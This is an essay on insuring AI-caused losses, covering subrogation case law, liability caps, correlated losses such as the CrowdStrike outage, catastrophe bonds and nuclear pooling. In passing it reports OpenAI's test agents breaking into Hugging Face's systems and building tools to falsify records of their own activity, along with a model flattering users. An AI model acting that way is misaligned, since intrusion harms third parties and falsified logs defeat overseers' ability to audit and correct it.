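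The outcome of a case can therefore depend on whether lost data counts as physical damage. In *Calvary Design Team v. Wasabi Technologies*, an attacker deleted all the data an engineering company had stored in the cloud, and the company paid a $4 million ransom to get it back. The court treated the deleted data as damaged property and let the negligence claim proceed, according to Hinckley Allen's *Co. hit by ransomware attack can sue IT firms for negligence*. The ruling could help the insurer of a firm whose files an AI agent deletes, but it helps less if the agent only copies them. Calvary was also a customer of both defendants, not a bystander. It had hired one as a consultant and bought storage from the other, according to *Negligence* (2026), a summary of the ruling.

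Even if a bystander's insurer wins, the developer may end up paying nothing. OpenAI's agreement requires customers to cover, without a cap, third-party claims related to the applications they build. If the bookshop's insurer recovered $1 million from a developer with such a clause, the developer could ask the property company for the $1 million plus its legal fees. The property company might refuse, since California courts are reluctant to make one party pay for another's active negligence unless the contract clearly requires it. Anthropic's clause is narrower and mainly covers customers' inputs and breaches of its usage rules. But the sensor readings that the model misread were also inputs, so the developer and the property company could still dispute who pays.

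### Axis v. Barracuda

Many deployers never deal with the developer because they buy an AI agent from a software company that built it on another company's model. An insurer can fail to recover from a company further up a supply chain like this, as in *Axis Insurance Company v. Barracuda Networks, Inc.* (2025), decided by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England.

Zoll, a medical device maker, bought email services from Fusion, which resold email archiving from Barracuda. In 2018 a Barracuda employee left a data port open while moving data, and Zoll said that Barracuda took a month to notice. Outsiders got access to patients' health information. The patients sued Zoll, which settled and then tried to make Fusion and Barracuda pay.

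Zoll had no contract with Barracuda, so it sued for negligence. A judge dismissed that claim in September 2021 under the economic loss doctrine, because Zoll had lost only money. FMG Law (2021) explains that Zoll tried to avoid the doctrine by arguing that federal health privacy law gave Barracuda an independent duty to protect the data. The judge rejected that argument. He also found that Zoll hadn't relied on any promise from Barracuda, and it wasn't clear that Zoll had known Barracuda was involved.

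Axis, Fusion's insurer, took over Zoll's and Fusion's remaining claims as part of a settlement. It argued that Barracuda should repay what Zoll had paid the patients because Barracuda had caused the breach. Massachusetts law allows such repayment only when one party is legally responsible for another's conduct, as an employer is for an employee's. The appeals court found no such relationship between Zoll and Barracuda, which it described as "an independent contractor's independent contractor."

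Fusion did have a contract with Barracuda, but it had broken a condition that required it to put suitable limits on liability in its own customer contracts. Fusion had left these out of its contract with Zoll. Axis argued that Barracuda had the right to audit those customer contracts and had never complained. The court held that Barracuda's silence did not waive the condition, because Barracuda had a right to audit the contracts but no duty to do so.

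A cyber insurer could avoid Fusion's mistake by reading a customer's contracts before selling it a policy. An AI insurer could do the same, and check whether a company that resells a model has passed on every term the developer requires. Correcting a missing clause at renewal would be much cheaper than arguing about it for five years after a breach.

An insurer doesn't always need a contract between its policyholder and the supplier to recover its money, although Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, concludes from this case and the Blackbaud case below that it does. The First Circuit ruled on one kind of repayment under Massachusetts law, and Zoll's negligence claim failed because its loss was financial. If Barracuda's software had burned down Zoll's factory, the insurer could have sued without a contract.

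### Travelers v. Blackbaud

Insurers did better in the Delaware Supreme Court's *Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America v. Blackbaud, Inc* (2026). Blackbaud sells schools and charities software for managing donations, and it stored their donors' data. In 2020 an attacker spent months in its systems, copied the data and demanded a ransom. Blackbaud first told its customers that they didn't need to do anything, then sent them a "toolkit" for investigating the breach themselves. The customers hired investigators and lawyers, notified donors and paid for credit monitoring.

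Travelers and three other insurers covered 97 of these customers and paid them more than $2.1 million. That is an average of about $22,000 each, so few of the claims would have been worth suing over separately. The insurers sued Blackbaud over all 97 claims in two complaints.

A lower court dismissed both complaints twice because the insurers hadn't set out, for each customer, what data the attacker had taken, which privacy laws applied and what the customer had spent. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed on February 13, 2026, holding that the insurers could supply these details later, when the two sides exchanged evidence. The customers had all signed the same contract and claimed the same failures, such as outdated servers that Blackbaud hadn't patched, and their expenses were similar. Blackbaud also knew better than anyone what data it had been storing.

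Sharing lawyers and experts can make such claims worth pursuing, as with small kitchen fires. If a joint suit over all 97 claims cost $600,000 and had a 40% chance of recovering $2.1 million, it would be worth bringing because the expected recovery would be $840,000.

A single fault in an AI model could often cause small losses at many companies. For example, a faulty update might make thousands of AI customer service agents promise refunds that their companies don't owe. Each company might lose only $20,000, but all of them would have used the same model, usually on the same standard terms, so their insurers could bring their claims against the developer together.

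Teppler and Davis (2026), in *Del. Blackbaud Ruling Signals A New Era For Cyberinsurance*, admit that the decision reads at first like a "procedural correction." It mostly is one. The court decided only that the insurers had described a valid claim, and it left several questions open:

- whether Blackbaud broke its contracts, and whether that caused the expenses
- whether the contracts cap or exclude some of the losses
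- whether Blackbaud has separate defenses against particular customers

The insurers also sued for negligence, but the lower court dismissed those claims and the insurers didn't appeal that ruling, so the decision doesn't help bystanders.

An AI insurer would face another problem, because both developers' terms require arbitration. Anthropic's customers give up class actions, and a single arbitrator decides each dispute. OpenAI's customers must bring their claims individually and can't combine arbitrations unless 25 or more customers with the same lawyers file similar claims within 90 days. The arbitration company then groups those claims into batches of up to 50, so 97 claims like those against Blackbaud would need two hearings. An insurer might argue that it is one claimant holding 97 claims, but an arbitrator wouldn't have to follow the Delaware decision.

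Both agreements also restrict customers' right to transfer the contract. That probably wouldn't stop an insurer from recovering from the developer, since American courts often treat subrogation differently from a voluntary transfer, but it gives the developer another point to dispute.

Government cases cost Blackbaud far more than insurers' claims did, as with Gree's dehumidifiers. By the end of 2023, Blackbaud had agreed to pay about $52 million to state attorneys general and the federal securities regulator, roughly 25 times what the insurers had paid its customers. Those cases ended before the insurers had established that they could sue.

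### Could Hugging Face's insurer recover from OpenAI?

Suppose an insurer had paid Hugging Face $5 million after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Even if Hugging Face bought services from OpenAI, the agents came from an internal test, not from those services. Hugging Face would therefore be a bystander, so the 12-month cap would probably not apply.

The insurer would have unusually good evidence. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a 37-page account of the incident and that two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis. A 2025 California law also stops developers from arguing in their defense that an AI system acted autonomously.

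But most of the $5 million would be for investigating the breach, replacing credentials and checking systems. A court could treat those costs as purely financial and dismiss a negligence claim, as the judge did with Zoll's. The insurer would also find the *Calvary* argument harder to make than Calvary did, because Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. If the agents had deleted those models, the insurer would have a much stronger case.

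The federal anti-hacking law might help, since it lets victims sue for the cost of responding to an intrusion once their losses reach $5,000 in a year. However, the access must be intentional. The agents were trying to get in, but OpenAI didn't tell them to, and it is unsettled whether a developer can intend what its agent does without instruction.

Suppose instead that a small software company had been running the agents on OpenAI's service, and that the company's insurer had paid Hugging Face the $5 million. If the company spent $100,000 a year with OpenAI, the insurer could recover at most $100,000, or 2% of what it paid, unless it proved gross negligence or willful misconduct. OpenAI would also cite its terms, which make customers responsible for what their agents do. OpenAI would therefore have much less reason to prevent the same damage from the same model.

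### Britain's pay-first rule for self-driving vehicles

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 was written for a similar problem. If an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the motor insurer must compensate the victim directly. The victim doesn't have to prove that the software was defective or that anybody was careless. The Act covers injuries and most property damage, but not damage to the vehicle itself. It also protects the person in the driver's seat, unless the accident was entirely their fault for letting the vehicle drive itself when they shouldn't have.

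The insurer can then recover what it paid from anyone who would have been liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer or a software supplier. It normally has two years to sue, starting when the insurer and the victim agree on the amount or a court decides it. In the American appliance cases, the insurer could lose part of its time to sue while it was still deciding whether to pay.

Suppose a self-driving car hits a cyclist and her injuries are worth £200,000. She has a simple claim against the car's insurer, which pays her. To recover the money, the insurer has to prove that the manufacturer would have been liable to her, with the usual difficulties over defects and causation. The Act moves that work from an injured cyclist to a company with engineers and lawyers, which should lead to more claims against manufacturers, but it doesn't make them liable for anything new. If insurers decide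 that suing is too expensive, drivers will pay for the manufacturer's mistakes through their premiums.

These rules came into force in April 2021, but they originally applied only to vehicles on an official list, which was empty for years. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 replaces the list with a system for authorizing self-driving vehicles, which the government planned to have fully working in the second half of 2027. The rule is a useful design, but no reported judgment appears to have tested the insurer's right to recover.

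An equivalent rule for AI agents would make the property company's liability insurer pay the bookshop first, whatever caused the flood, and then pursue the developer. The property company's contract wouldn't limit that claim, because the insurer would be using the bookshop's rights. But the British rule depends on nearly every vehicle having insurance, and many deployers have no insurance that covers AI. The café that lost only sales would also still have no claim to pass on.

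### Higher caps, better logs and rights that contracts can't remove

Deployers can try to negotiate better terms. Honigman advises them to seek compensation for third-party claims over a model's output, insist on specific accuracy levels, and require suppliers to carry insurance that covers AI. Large customers sometimes succeed. The version of OpenAI's agreement that the US government approved for its agencies in April 2026 keeps the 12-month cap but lifts it for fraud and for injury or death caused by OpenAI's negligence. It also drops the customer's promise to cover claims over its own applications. A property company that spends $60,000 a year has much less bargaining power.

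The property company's insurer could give it a reason to seek a higher cap on the developer's liability by offering a lower premium. If there is a 2% chance each year of $3 million in water damage, and a 40% chance of proving that the developer was responsible, the right to recover is worth up to $480 a year with a $60,000 cap and up to $24,000 with a $3 million cap. With the higher cap, the insurer could therefore cut the premium by up to about $23,500, less its legal costs. The developer would want about that much in return for accepting the risk. Both sides gain only if the developer can prevent floods more cheaply than the property company and its insurer can, which it often could when the fault is in the model.

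A higher cap makes little difference if nobody can prove what happened. For the earlier $50 million example, the table shows how much the developer saves each year by adding the $300,000 safeguard. It assumes insurers have a 40% chance of proving their case without reliable logs and an 80% chance with them.

| Who has paid the loss, and what limits recovery | Without reliable logs | With reliable logs |
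|---|---|---|
| Deployer's insurer, $2 million cap | $8,000 | $16,000 |
| Deployer's insurer, $40 million cap | $160,000 | $320,000 |
| Deployer's insurer, no cap | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Bystanders' insurers, physical damage | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Bystanders' insurers, purely financial loss | Nothing | Nothing |

Getting the developer to buy the safeguard requires both removing the $2 million cap and improving the logs, except when bystanders suffer physical damage. In those cases, better logs alone are enough.

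Legislators could require developers and deployers to keep logs for as long as a victim has to sue, and to share the relevant part with an insurer that has paid a claim. In 2022 the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in Britain, recommended that companies keep data from self-driving vehicles for 39 months, slightly longer than the usual three-year deadline for injury claims. At least one copy of the logs should be stored where AI agents can't access it, because OpenAI's agents spent days building tools to falsify records of their own activity, according to Rosanes.

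A law could also give insurers a right to recover that contracts can't remove. The law would have to override liability caps as well as waivers of subrogation, because a right to sue is worth little if a cap limits recovery to 4% of the loss. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would restrict contract terms that limit a developer's liability to deployers. The main objection to such a law is that developers would raise prices for everyone, including customers with low-risk uses such as writing newsletters. Deployers might also take less care if they knew the developer would pay.

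A narrower rule would keep liability caps between businesses but stop developers from passing bystanders' claims back to their customers when the model was at fault. The newsletter writers would pay little for this rule, since they rarely harm bystanders. The bookshop's insurer could then recover its $1 million from the developer, and the developer could not reclaim it from the property company.

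## Limiting losses that strike many policyholders at once

If a faulty update made thousands of AI agents promise refunds, insurers could bring their claims against the developer together, but they would all have to pay their own policyholders within the same few weeks. Correlated losses, which strike many policyholders at once because of a shared cause, can bankrupt an insurer even if it has judged each policyholder's risk correctly.

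### Why a shared cause breaks the pool

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million loss. It expects 10 losses, or $100 million of claims. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year strays from the average, is

$10 million × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $31 million.

The insurer can make its results steadier by growing. With 100,000 such policies, the standard deviation is only about 3% of expected claims.

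Now suppose that the losses on any two policies have a correlation of 0.1, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always happen together. With *n* policies and a correlation of *ρ*, the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is larger by a factor of

1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ* = 1 + 999 × 0.1 = 100.9.

The standard deviation is therefore about ten times larger, or $316 million. Selling more policies no longer helps, because the standard deviation stays above three times expected claims however many the insurer sells.

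The money an insurer needs also depends on how large its losses are in bad years. In the table, most years bring a few unrelated losses, but occasionally a shared failure hits a third or a half of the customers. Expected claims are $100 million a year in every column.

| | Independent losses | Shared failure one year in 100 | Shared failure one year in 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two policies | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
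| Average claims in an ordinary year | $100 million | $68 million | $80 million |
| Average claims in a year with a shared failure | None | $3.2 billion | $5.1 billion |
| Money needed to pay every claim in 99.5% of years | $190 million | $3.2 billion | $180 million |

If losses are independent, the insurer needs $90 million of capital on top of its expected claims. If investors want a 10% annual return on that capital, each policy costs about $109,000 before expenses. If a shared failure occurs one year in 100, the insurer needs about $3.1 billion of capital, and the same policy costs about $413,000. Few customers would pay that for $100,000 of expected claims. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a premium reflecting the largest possible shared loss would exceed what any customer would plausibly pay.

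The case in the last column is more dangerous because the policy looks cheap. A failure that happens one year in 250 falls outside the European 99.5% standard, so an insurer could comply while holding $180 million and charging about as much as if losses were independent, then owe $5.1 billion when the failure happened. Until then, a more cautious competitor would lose customers to it every year.

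If insurers priced shared failures accurately, deployers would have a strong reason to prepare for them. In the middle column, a customer whose systems would keep working through the shared failure should pay over $300,000 a year less than the others. The insurer would have to test whether the systems would keep working, for example by making the customer switch off its usual model for a day.

### What AI systems share

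*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. A fault in one of those models can reach thousands of deployers at once. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because the model had begun flattering users and reinforcing delusions. Any product that used the updated version would have had the same fault at the same time.

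Many policyholders can also suffer losses at once without relying on the same model. Researchers found a flaw that could have leaked customer data from every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce software. Others have shown that malicious instructions can spread from one agent to the next, though so far only in demonstrations. Agents can also make one another behave worse. In 2023 users coaxed Microsoft's Bing chatbot into acting evil and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts when it searched the web, which made the evil persona easier to bring out again.

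A court ruling could also cause losses for many policyholders at once. If a high court decided that developers owe bystanders for purely financial losses, thousands of past incidents could become claims on policies that insurers had already priced and sold. Safeguards adopted after the ruling could not prevent those losses. Trout and colleagues note that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

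Many companies that build on AI models keep a second developer's model ready as a backup. That helps when the first model stops working, but less when it keeps running and gives bad answers, because nobody knows to switch. The backup may also make the same mistake. *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) describes a study by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen, which warns that systems from different suppliers can share data, design and ways of reasoning. The study relies on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, so its findings are informed opinion rather than measurement.

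Test results support the warning. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

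Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% he predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Chen also proves that these pairwise correlations cannot determine how often every model fails together, which is why the last two columns of the table can have the same correlation and such different bad years. The test result rests on only 17 problems, some of which may have been flawed, and it measures wrong answers rather than insurance claims. But an insurer that spreads its customers across several developers shouldn't assume that their losses are now independent.

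Insurers may also share an error. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) gives the example of a language model that mistakes threatened lawsuits for ones already filed. If several insurers used that model to read their files, they would all misjudge their claims in the same direction.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The best-measured precedent is a failure of ordinary software. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, and airlines, hospitals and banks lost days of work.

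Parametrix, a company that models cloud outages for insurers, estimated that the outage cost the Fortune 500, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses, and that insurance would cover 10% to 20% of that, or roughly $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. CyberCube, another modeling firm, estimated that cyber insurers would lose between $400 million and $1.5 billion worldwide. Both firms' figures are early estimates, not counts of paid claims. The insured share was small because big companies had large deductibles and low coverage limits, and many policies pay for an interruption only after it has lasted eight hours or more.

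Insurers could bear those losses easily, but an AI failure could be much worse for them. Everyone could see that their computers had crashed, so the losses began to shrink within hours. If a model gave bad tax advice for two months before anyone noticed, the losses would grow throughout that time. Many would also be third-party claims, which have no waiting period.

The outage also showed that customers may have to bear most of their losses themselves. Delta Air Lines said it lost $500 million, while CrowdStrike argued that their contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions. In 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta proceed with a claim of gross negligence, one of the few ways around such a cap.

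CrowdStrike has since released updates of this kind in stages, which is probably the cheapest way to limit shared losses. If a developer sends an update to 2% of its customers first and finds the fault there, only 20 of the 1,000 policyholders have a loss, and the insurer pays $200 million instead of $10 billion. Staging works best for faults that appear quickly. It also delays urgent security fixes, so an insurer that required it would need to exempt those.

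### Limits, exclusions and reinsurance

Insurers currently limit shared AI losses mostly by covering less. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a developer's mistake that caused a thousand losses at once. The Tom's Hardware article *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* reports that Chubb agreed to cover some AI incidents but excluded "widespread" ones. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude failures at the big model developers for now, and call exclusions and low limits blunt but effective.

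Suppose the insurer in the middle column limits its payment for a shared failure to $1 million per customer. Its average loss in a bad year falls from $3.2 billion to roughly $0.3 billion, and each affected customer bears the other $9 million of its own loss. Customers then have a good reason to keep a working backup, but they can't repair the model, and their contracts with the developer probably cap what they can recover. The limit protects the insurer by leaving most of the loss with customers, who can prepare for the failure but can't prevent it, and an exclusion would leave them with all of it.

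Reinsurance also works less well for AI failures than for natural disasters. A reinsurer can cover hurricanes in Florida and earthquakes in Japan because they rarely happen together. An AI model used in both places can fail in both on the same day. Spreading that loss over more reinsurers makes bankruptcy less likely but doesn't make the loss smaller.

Reinsurers could still help improve safety, because each covers many insurers and can see risks accumulating that no single insurer would notice. A reinsurer could refuse to cover insurers that don't record which models their customers depend on. Trout and colleagues report that nobody systematically tracks these dependencies yet. With those records, reinsurers could charge more to cover the most widely used models, and would have a strong reason to pay for testing them.

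### Catastrophe bonds

If insurers and reinsurers have too little capital, investors might provide more. In a catastrophe bond, investors put money into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets. The sponsor pays them a high yearly return, called a coupon. If the disaster specified in the bond happens, some or all of the investors' money goes toward the losses. Because the investors put up the money in advance, the sponsor doesn't have to worry that they will fail to pay.

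In AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), Reti and Weil propose that AI developers sponsor such bonds. They assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want four to six times that amount on top for taking such an uncertain risk, so the coupon would be

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%.

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could provide about $350 million to $500 million of cover. That is less than a tenth of what CrowdStrike's mistake cost the Fortune 500. Reti and Weil think the market could later grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion.

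To make developers safer, Reti and Weil would add to the coupon a surcharge based on an independent index of each developer's safety practices. If the surcharge varied by four percentage points, the best-rated developer would pay $4 million a year less than the worst-rated on $100 million of cover. That saving would easily pay for the $300,000 safeguard in the running example. But it is small for companies that, by Reti and Weil's account, already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety and compliance, and it wouldn't persuade one of them to delay a major release.

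The proposal also needs a trigger, the event that releases the money, and they discuss three:

- **A court award.** This is accurate but could take years.
- **A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources.** This is fast, but the event might happen without doing much harm, or the harm might happen without the event.
- **Total AI losses across the industry.** This avoids arguments about which developer was responsible, but it also weakens each developer's reason to be careful.

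One proposal combines two triggers. A measurable failure would move investors' money into escrow, and a court's finding of liability would release it. This would protect investors from false alarms, but victims would still have to wait for the court.

Leung and colleagues think nobody has issued such a bond because there is no accepted trigger. Wind speed can trigger a hurricane bond, but a model's outage or withdrawal may be a poor guide to what insurers will owe. Reti and Weil acknowledge that investors would also lose money on the bond just as their AI shares were falling in value. Investors might therefore demand an even higher coupon. Even in cyber insurance, bonds supply only about 0.5% of the cover, according to Trout and colleagues.

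It is also unclear why a large developer would buy this cover voluntarily. At these prices it would pay $10 million a year for at most $100 million of cover, with an expected payout of $1.4 million to $2 million. It could probably afford a $100 million loss without the cover. Reti and Weil suggest that regulators could require the bonds. They also argue that if the bonds failed to sell, this would show that the risk might be higher than developers had assumed, but investors might also decline to buy because they didn't trust the trigger or couldn't judge the risk.

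### How America insures nuclear reactors

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress has extended to 2065, provides for nuclear accidents too costly for any insurer to cover. The operator of each large nuclear plant must buy $500 million of liability insurance from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool in which insurers combine their capital. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus 5% for legal costs, at no more than about $25 million a year. These payments are called retrospective premiums because operators owe them only after an accident.

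With about 95 reactors, the retrospective premiums add almost $16 billion. Trout and colleagues give about $13 billion, which matches the amounts before a 2023 inflation adjustment. The primary insurance and the retrospective premiums together are also the liability ceiling. Operators owe nothing beyond about $16 billion, and Congress has promised only to decide what to do about any further losses.

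U.S. nuclear liability insurance covers whoever is liable, including suppliers, and operators give up most of their legal defenses after a serious accident. Victims therefore don't have to prove who was careless. Insurers paid about $71 million after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and no accident has yet required retrospective premiums.

If an accident did $10 billion of harm, the pool would pay $500 million and each reactor's operator would pay $100 million. The operator that caused the accident would pay the same per reactor as the others, or 1% of the harm, so the shared payments give it little reason to be careful. But each operator would save as much by preventing an accident at another operator's plant as at its own, which gives it a good reason to monitor the others.

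#### Did it make plants safer?

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that insurance helped make nuclear plants safer. American Nuclear Insurers sends engineers to inspect plants and make recommendations to the operators. The operators also own a mutual insurer that covers damage to their plants, and it requires them to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute raised them with the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

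It is less clear how much of this was due to insurance. Reddy suggests that operators set up the institute partly because they might have to pay for one another's accidents. But Congress introduced the retrospective premiums in 1975, and the operators founded the institute only in 1979, months after Three Mile Island, when they also feared much stricter regulation. Even without liability, an operator has a lot to lose, because a serious accident destroys its own reactor.

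Critics regard the liability ceiling as a subsidy because it gives reactor operators free protection against losses above it. In 1990 the economists Dubin and Rothwell valued the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year. Heyes and Liston-Heyes recalculated it in 1998 as about $2.3 million, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated $600,000 in 2008. The highest estimate is more than 36 times the lowest, largely because nobody knows how likely a very large accident is.

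Trout answers that a ceiling does little harm if it is well above what the company could pay anyway. He suggests that raising a ceiling for AI developers far beyond $200 billion would make them do less rather than take more care. That is plausible, but doing less can be the right outcome, as it would have been for the judgment-proof developer whose system wasn't worth its risks.

AI developers would have a stronger reason to be careful than nuclear operators do if fewer of them shared each loss. If five developers shared a loss equally, the one responsible would pay a fifth of it instead of a ninety-fifth. But AI developers compete with each other and guard their methods, so any compulsory AI mutual would have to inspect them without leaking what it learned. Most American utilities had regional monopolies when they founded the institute, so they could show one another their mistakes without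 losing customers.

### What a government gets for its backstop

After the September 11, 2001 attacks, insurers excluded terrorism from many policies. Banks wouldn't lend without the cover, and large construction projects stopped. In 2002 Congress agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorism. The government now pays 80% of an insurer's losses above a deductible, until total annual losses reach $100 billion, and charges nothing in advance. Cover became available again, but Trout and colleagues call the program a "straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard.

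Leung and colleagues likewise rate moral hazard as higher for government backstops than for pools or bonds. An AI developer that expects taxpayers to pay for a disaster has less reason to prevent one. But it may expect that even without a formal backstop, because a government is unlikely to leave millions of victims without help. Trout and colleagues therefore argue that governments should commit to a backstop beforehand and attach conditions, such as security requirements, audits or a premium. That seems right, provided the government enforces those conditions, since an unconditional promise would only confirm what developers already hoped.

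### Losses that no insurer could pay

An insurer bases its premium on what it expects to pay, and it can't pay more than it has. Suppose a safeguard would cut the yearly chance of a $20 trillion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%, preventing $20 billion of expected harm a year. If all the world's insurers together could pay $1 trillion, the safeguard would reduce their expected payments by only $1 billion a year. A developer insured by all of them would buy the safeguard at $500 million a year but not at $5 billion, even though it would be well worth the higher price. Even $1 trillion is optimistic, because a disaster that large would also destroy much of the value of the shares and bonds that insurers hold.

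If a disaster killed everyone, no one would be left to make a claim, so an insurer that cared only about profit would charge nothing for the risk, whether it was one in a million or one in ten. Catastrophe bonds have the same problem. Investors wouldn't ask for a higher coupon to cover a disaster that would kill them too, so the bond's price wouldn't reflect the chance of human extinction.

Reti and Weil expect their bonds to make extinction less likely anyway, because the safety practices that prevent smaller disasters should also help prevent the worst ones. Better containment would do this, for example, if the same weakness could let out both a harmless agent and a very dangerous one. It would not help against a danger that gave no warning in smaller accidents.

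Weil has also proposed that courts add punitive damages when a developer causes a smaller accident that could easily have become a catastrophe. Suppose one in 100,000 such accidents would have led to the $20 trillion disaster. Adding $200 million to the damages in each of the others would make the developer pay for the risk before a disaster left no one to collect. But a court would have no past disasters from which to estimate the odds, and if they were really one in 10,000, the extra payment should be $2 billion.

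## Checking whether insurance reduced harm

Suppose an insurer covers AI agents only if customers install certain safeguards, and its claims fall by a third over the next two years. Claims may have fallen because the models improved for other reasons, the policy attracted careful companies, or customers stopped reporting losses, though the insurer will probably present the drop as proof that insurance makes AI safer.

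Insurance has made AI safer only if total harm, including harm to people who never make a claim, is lower than it would have been with liability alone. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers have to compare companies whose insurance changed with similar companies whose insurance didn't. A few studies of other industries have done this, but there are few such comparisons for cyber insurance, the closest precedent for AI.

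### Why falling claims can mislead

Forrester's *The State Of Cyber Insurance, 2025* (2025) reports that companies with standalone cyber policies have fewer breaches. That could be true even if the policies do nothing to prevent them. Suppose 1,000 companies have a good security team and a 2% chance of a breach each year, while another 1,000 have no team and a 6% chance. If 800 of the well-protected companies buy insurance and only 200 of the others do, 2.8% of insured companies will have a breach, compared with 5.2% of uninsured ones. Insurers widen the gap when they turn away companies with poor security.

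Riskier customers sometimes buy more cover. In 1995 the economists Wheelock and Wilson found that Kansas banks in the state's deposit insurance system were more likely to fail than banks outside it. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) note in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* that insurance may have made those banks reckless, or that reckless banks may have been keener to join.

Claims can also fall while harm stays the same. A higher deductible removes small claims from the insurer's records, and a customer that expects a claim to raise its premium may pay for the loss itself instead. Refused claims are probably a smaller problem, at least in cyber insurance. The Geneva Association (2026) cites a global study in which 92% of the possible losses that customers reported fell within their cover, though that figure excludes unreported losses.

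Companies can report safeguards that they haven't fully adopted. One electronics maker told its insurer, Travelers, that it required a second proof of identity at login, but it used one only on its firewall. Researchers who counted questionnaire answers would record an improvement in security that hadn't happened.

### Oil wells in Texas

The best evidence that compulsory cover can reduce harm comes from oil and gas drilling. A company that stops using a well is supposed to plug it to keep it from polluting groundwater. Small Texas drillers could avoid the cost of plugging by going bankrupt and leaving their wells to the state.

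In 2001 Texas passed a law that required every driller to post a bond, usually a promise by an insurer to pay the state if the driller didn't. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers based the price of this cover on each driller's finances and safety record. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the law's effects.

The rule took effect for each company when it renewed its annual license, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had already assigned the renewal months, so companies couldn't choose when it applied to them. In any month of that year, Boomhower could compare the output of companies that already needed a bond with that of companies that didn't yet. For pollution and accidents, he compared the years before and after the law, and used Louisiana, which had not changed its rules, as a check.

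Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* gives the main results:

- The share of companies leaving the industry rose by 5 to 7 percentage points that year, from about 10%. More than a quarter of the smallest fifth left.
- Companies that left abandoned 65% fewer wells for each site they had operated. Among the smallest four-fifths of companies the reduction was 76%.
- Violations of water protection rules fell by 25%.
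- Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases from a well, fell by 51% compared with Louisiana.

The 65% and 51% figures are imprecise, and the true reduction in each case could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to more than 90%. The figures for violations and for wells abandoned by smaller companies are more precise. Texas changed several other drilling rules in 2001 and 2002, but these changes were mostly procedural and are unlikely to explain such large effects.

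This study comes close to the right comparison, because before the law many drillers faced liability alone and could avoid it through bankruptcy. But a bond differs from liability insurance because an insurer that pays out on a bond can usually demand the money back from the driller, so the bond creates little moral hazard. The study shows that harm fell when judgment-proof companies had to arrange for someone to pay, but not that a policy under which the insurer bears the loss would work as well.

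Much of the improvement also came about because the drillers with the worst records left and larger companies with better records took over most of their production. The large drillers' violations barely changed. This suggests compulsory cover might do little to change how OpenAI or Google handles ordinary accidents, since companies that size can already pay for them. It could have more effect on small developers, partly by driving some of them out of business.

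The companies that take over may not be safer, though. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman find in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that American wells with low revenue often pass to companies with less revenue, which are then less likely to plug them. A study of AI should therefore follow the model as well as the developer. Otherwise a developer could sell a risky model to a company with no assets and appear to have become safer.

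### Underground fuel tanks in three states

Yin and colleagues studied what happens when an insurer starts charging for risk. In the late 1980s, new federal rules required gas stations to show that they could pay for leaks from their underground tanks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds that covered the cost of leaks for a flat fee, typically about $100 per tank a year. An owner with a rusting 30-year-old tank paid the same as an owner with a new tank that couldn't rust.

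Michigan's fund ran out of money, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance. Illinois's fund also ran short, but the state raised its fuel tax and kept the fund. Private insurers charged much more for riskier tanks. One large insurer's base price in 2004 ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a very old single-walled one.

| State | Cover after mid-1995 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
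|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance, priced by risk | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund, flat fee | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
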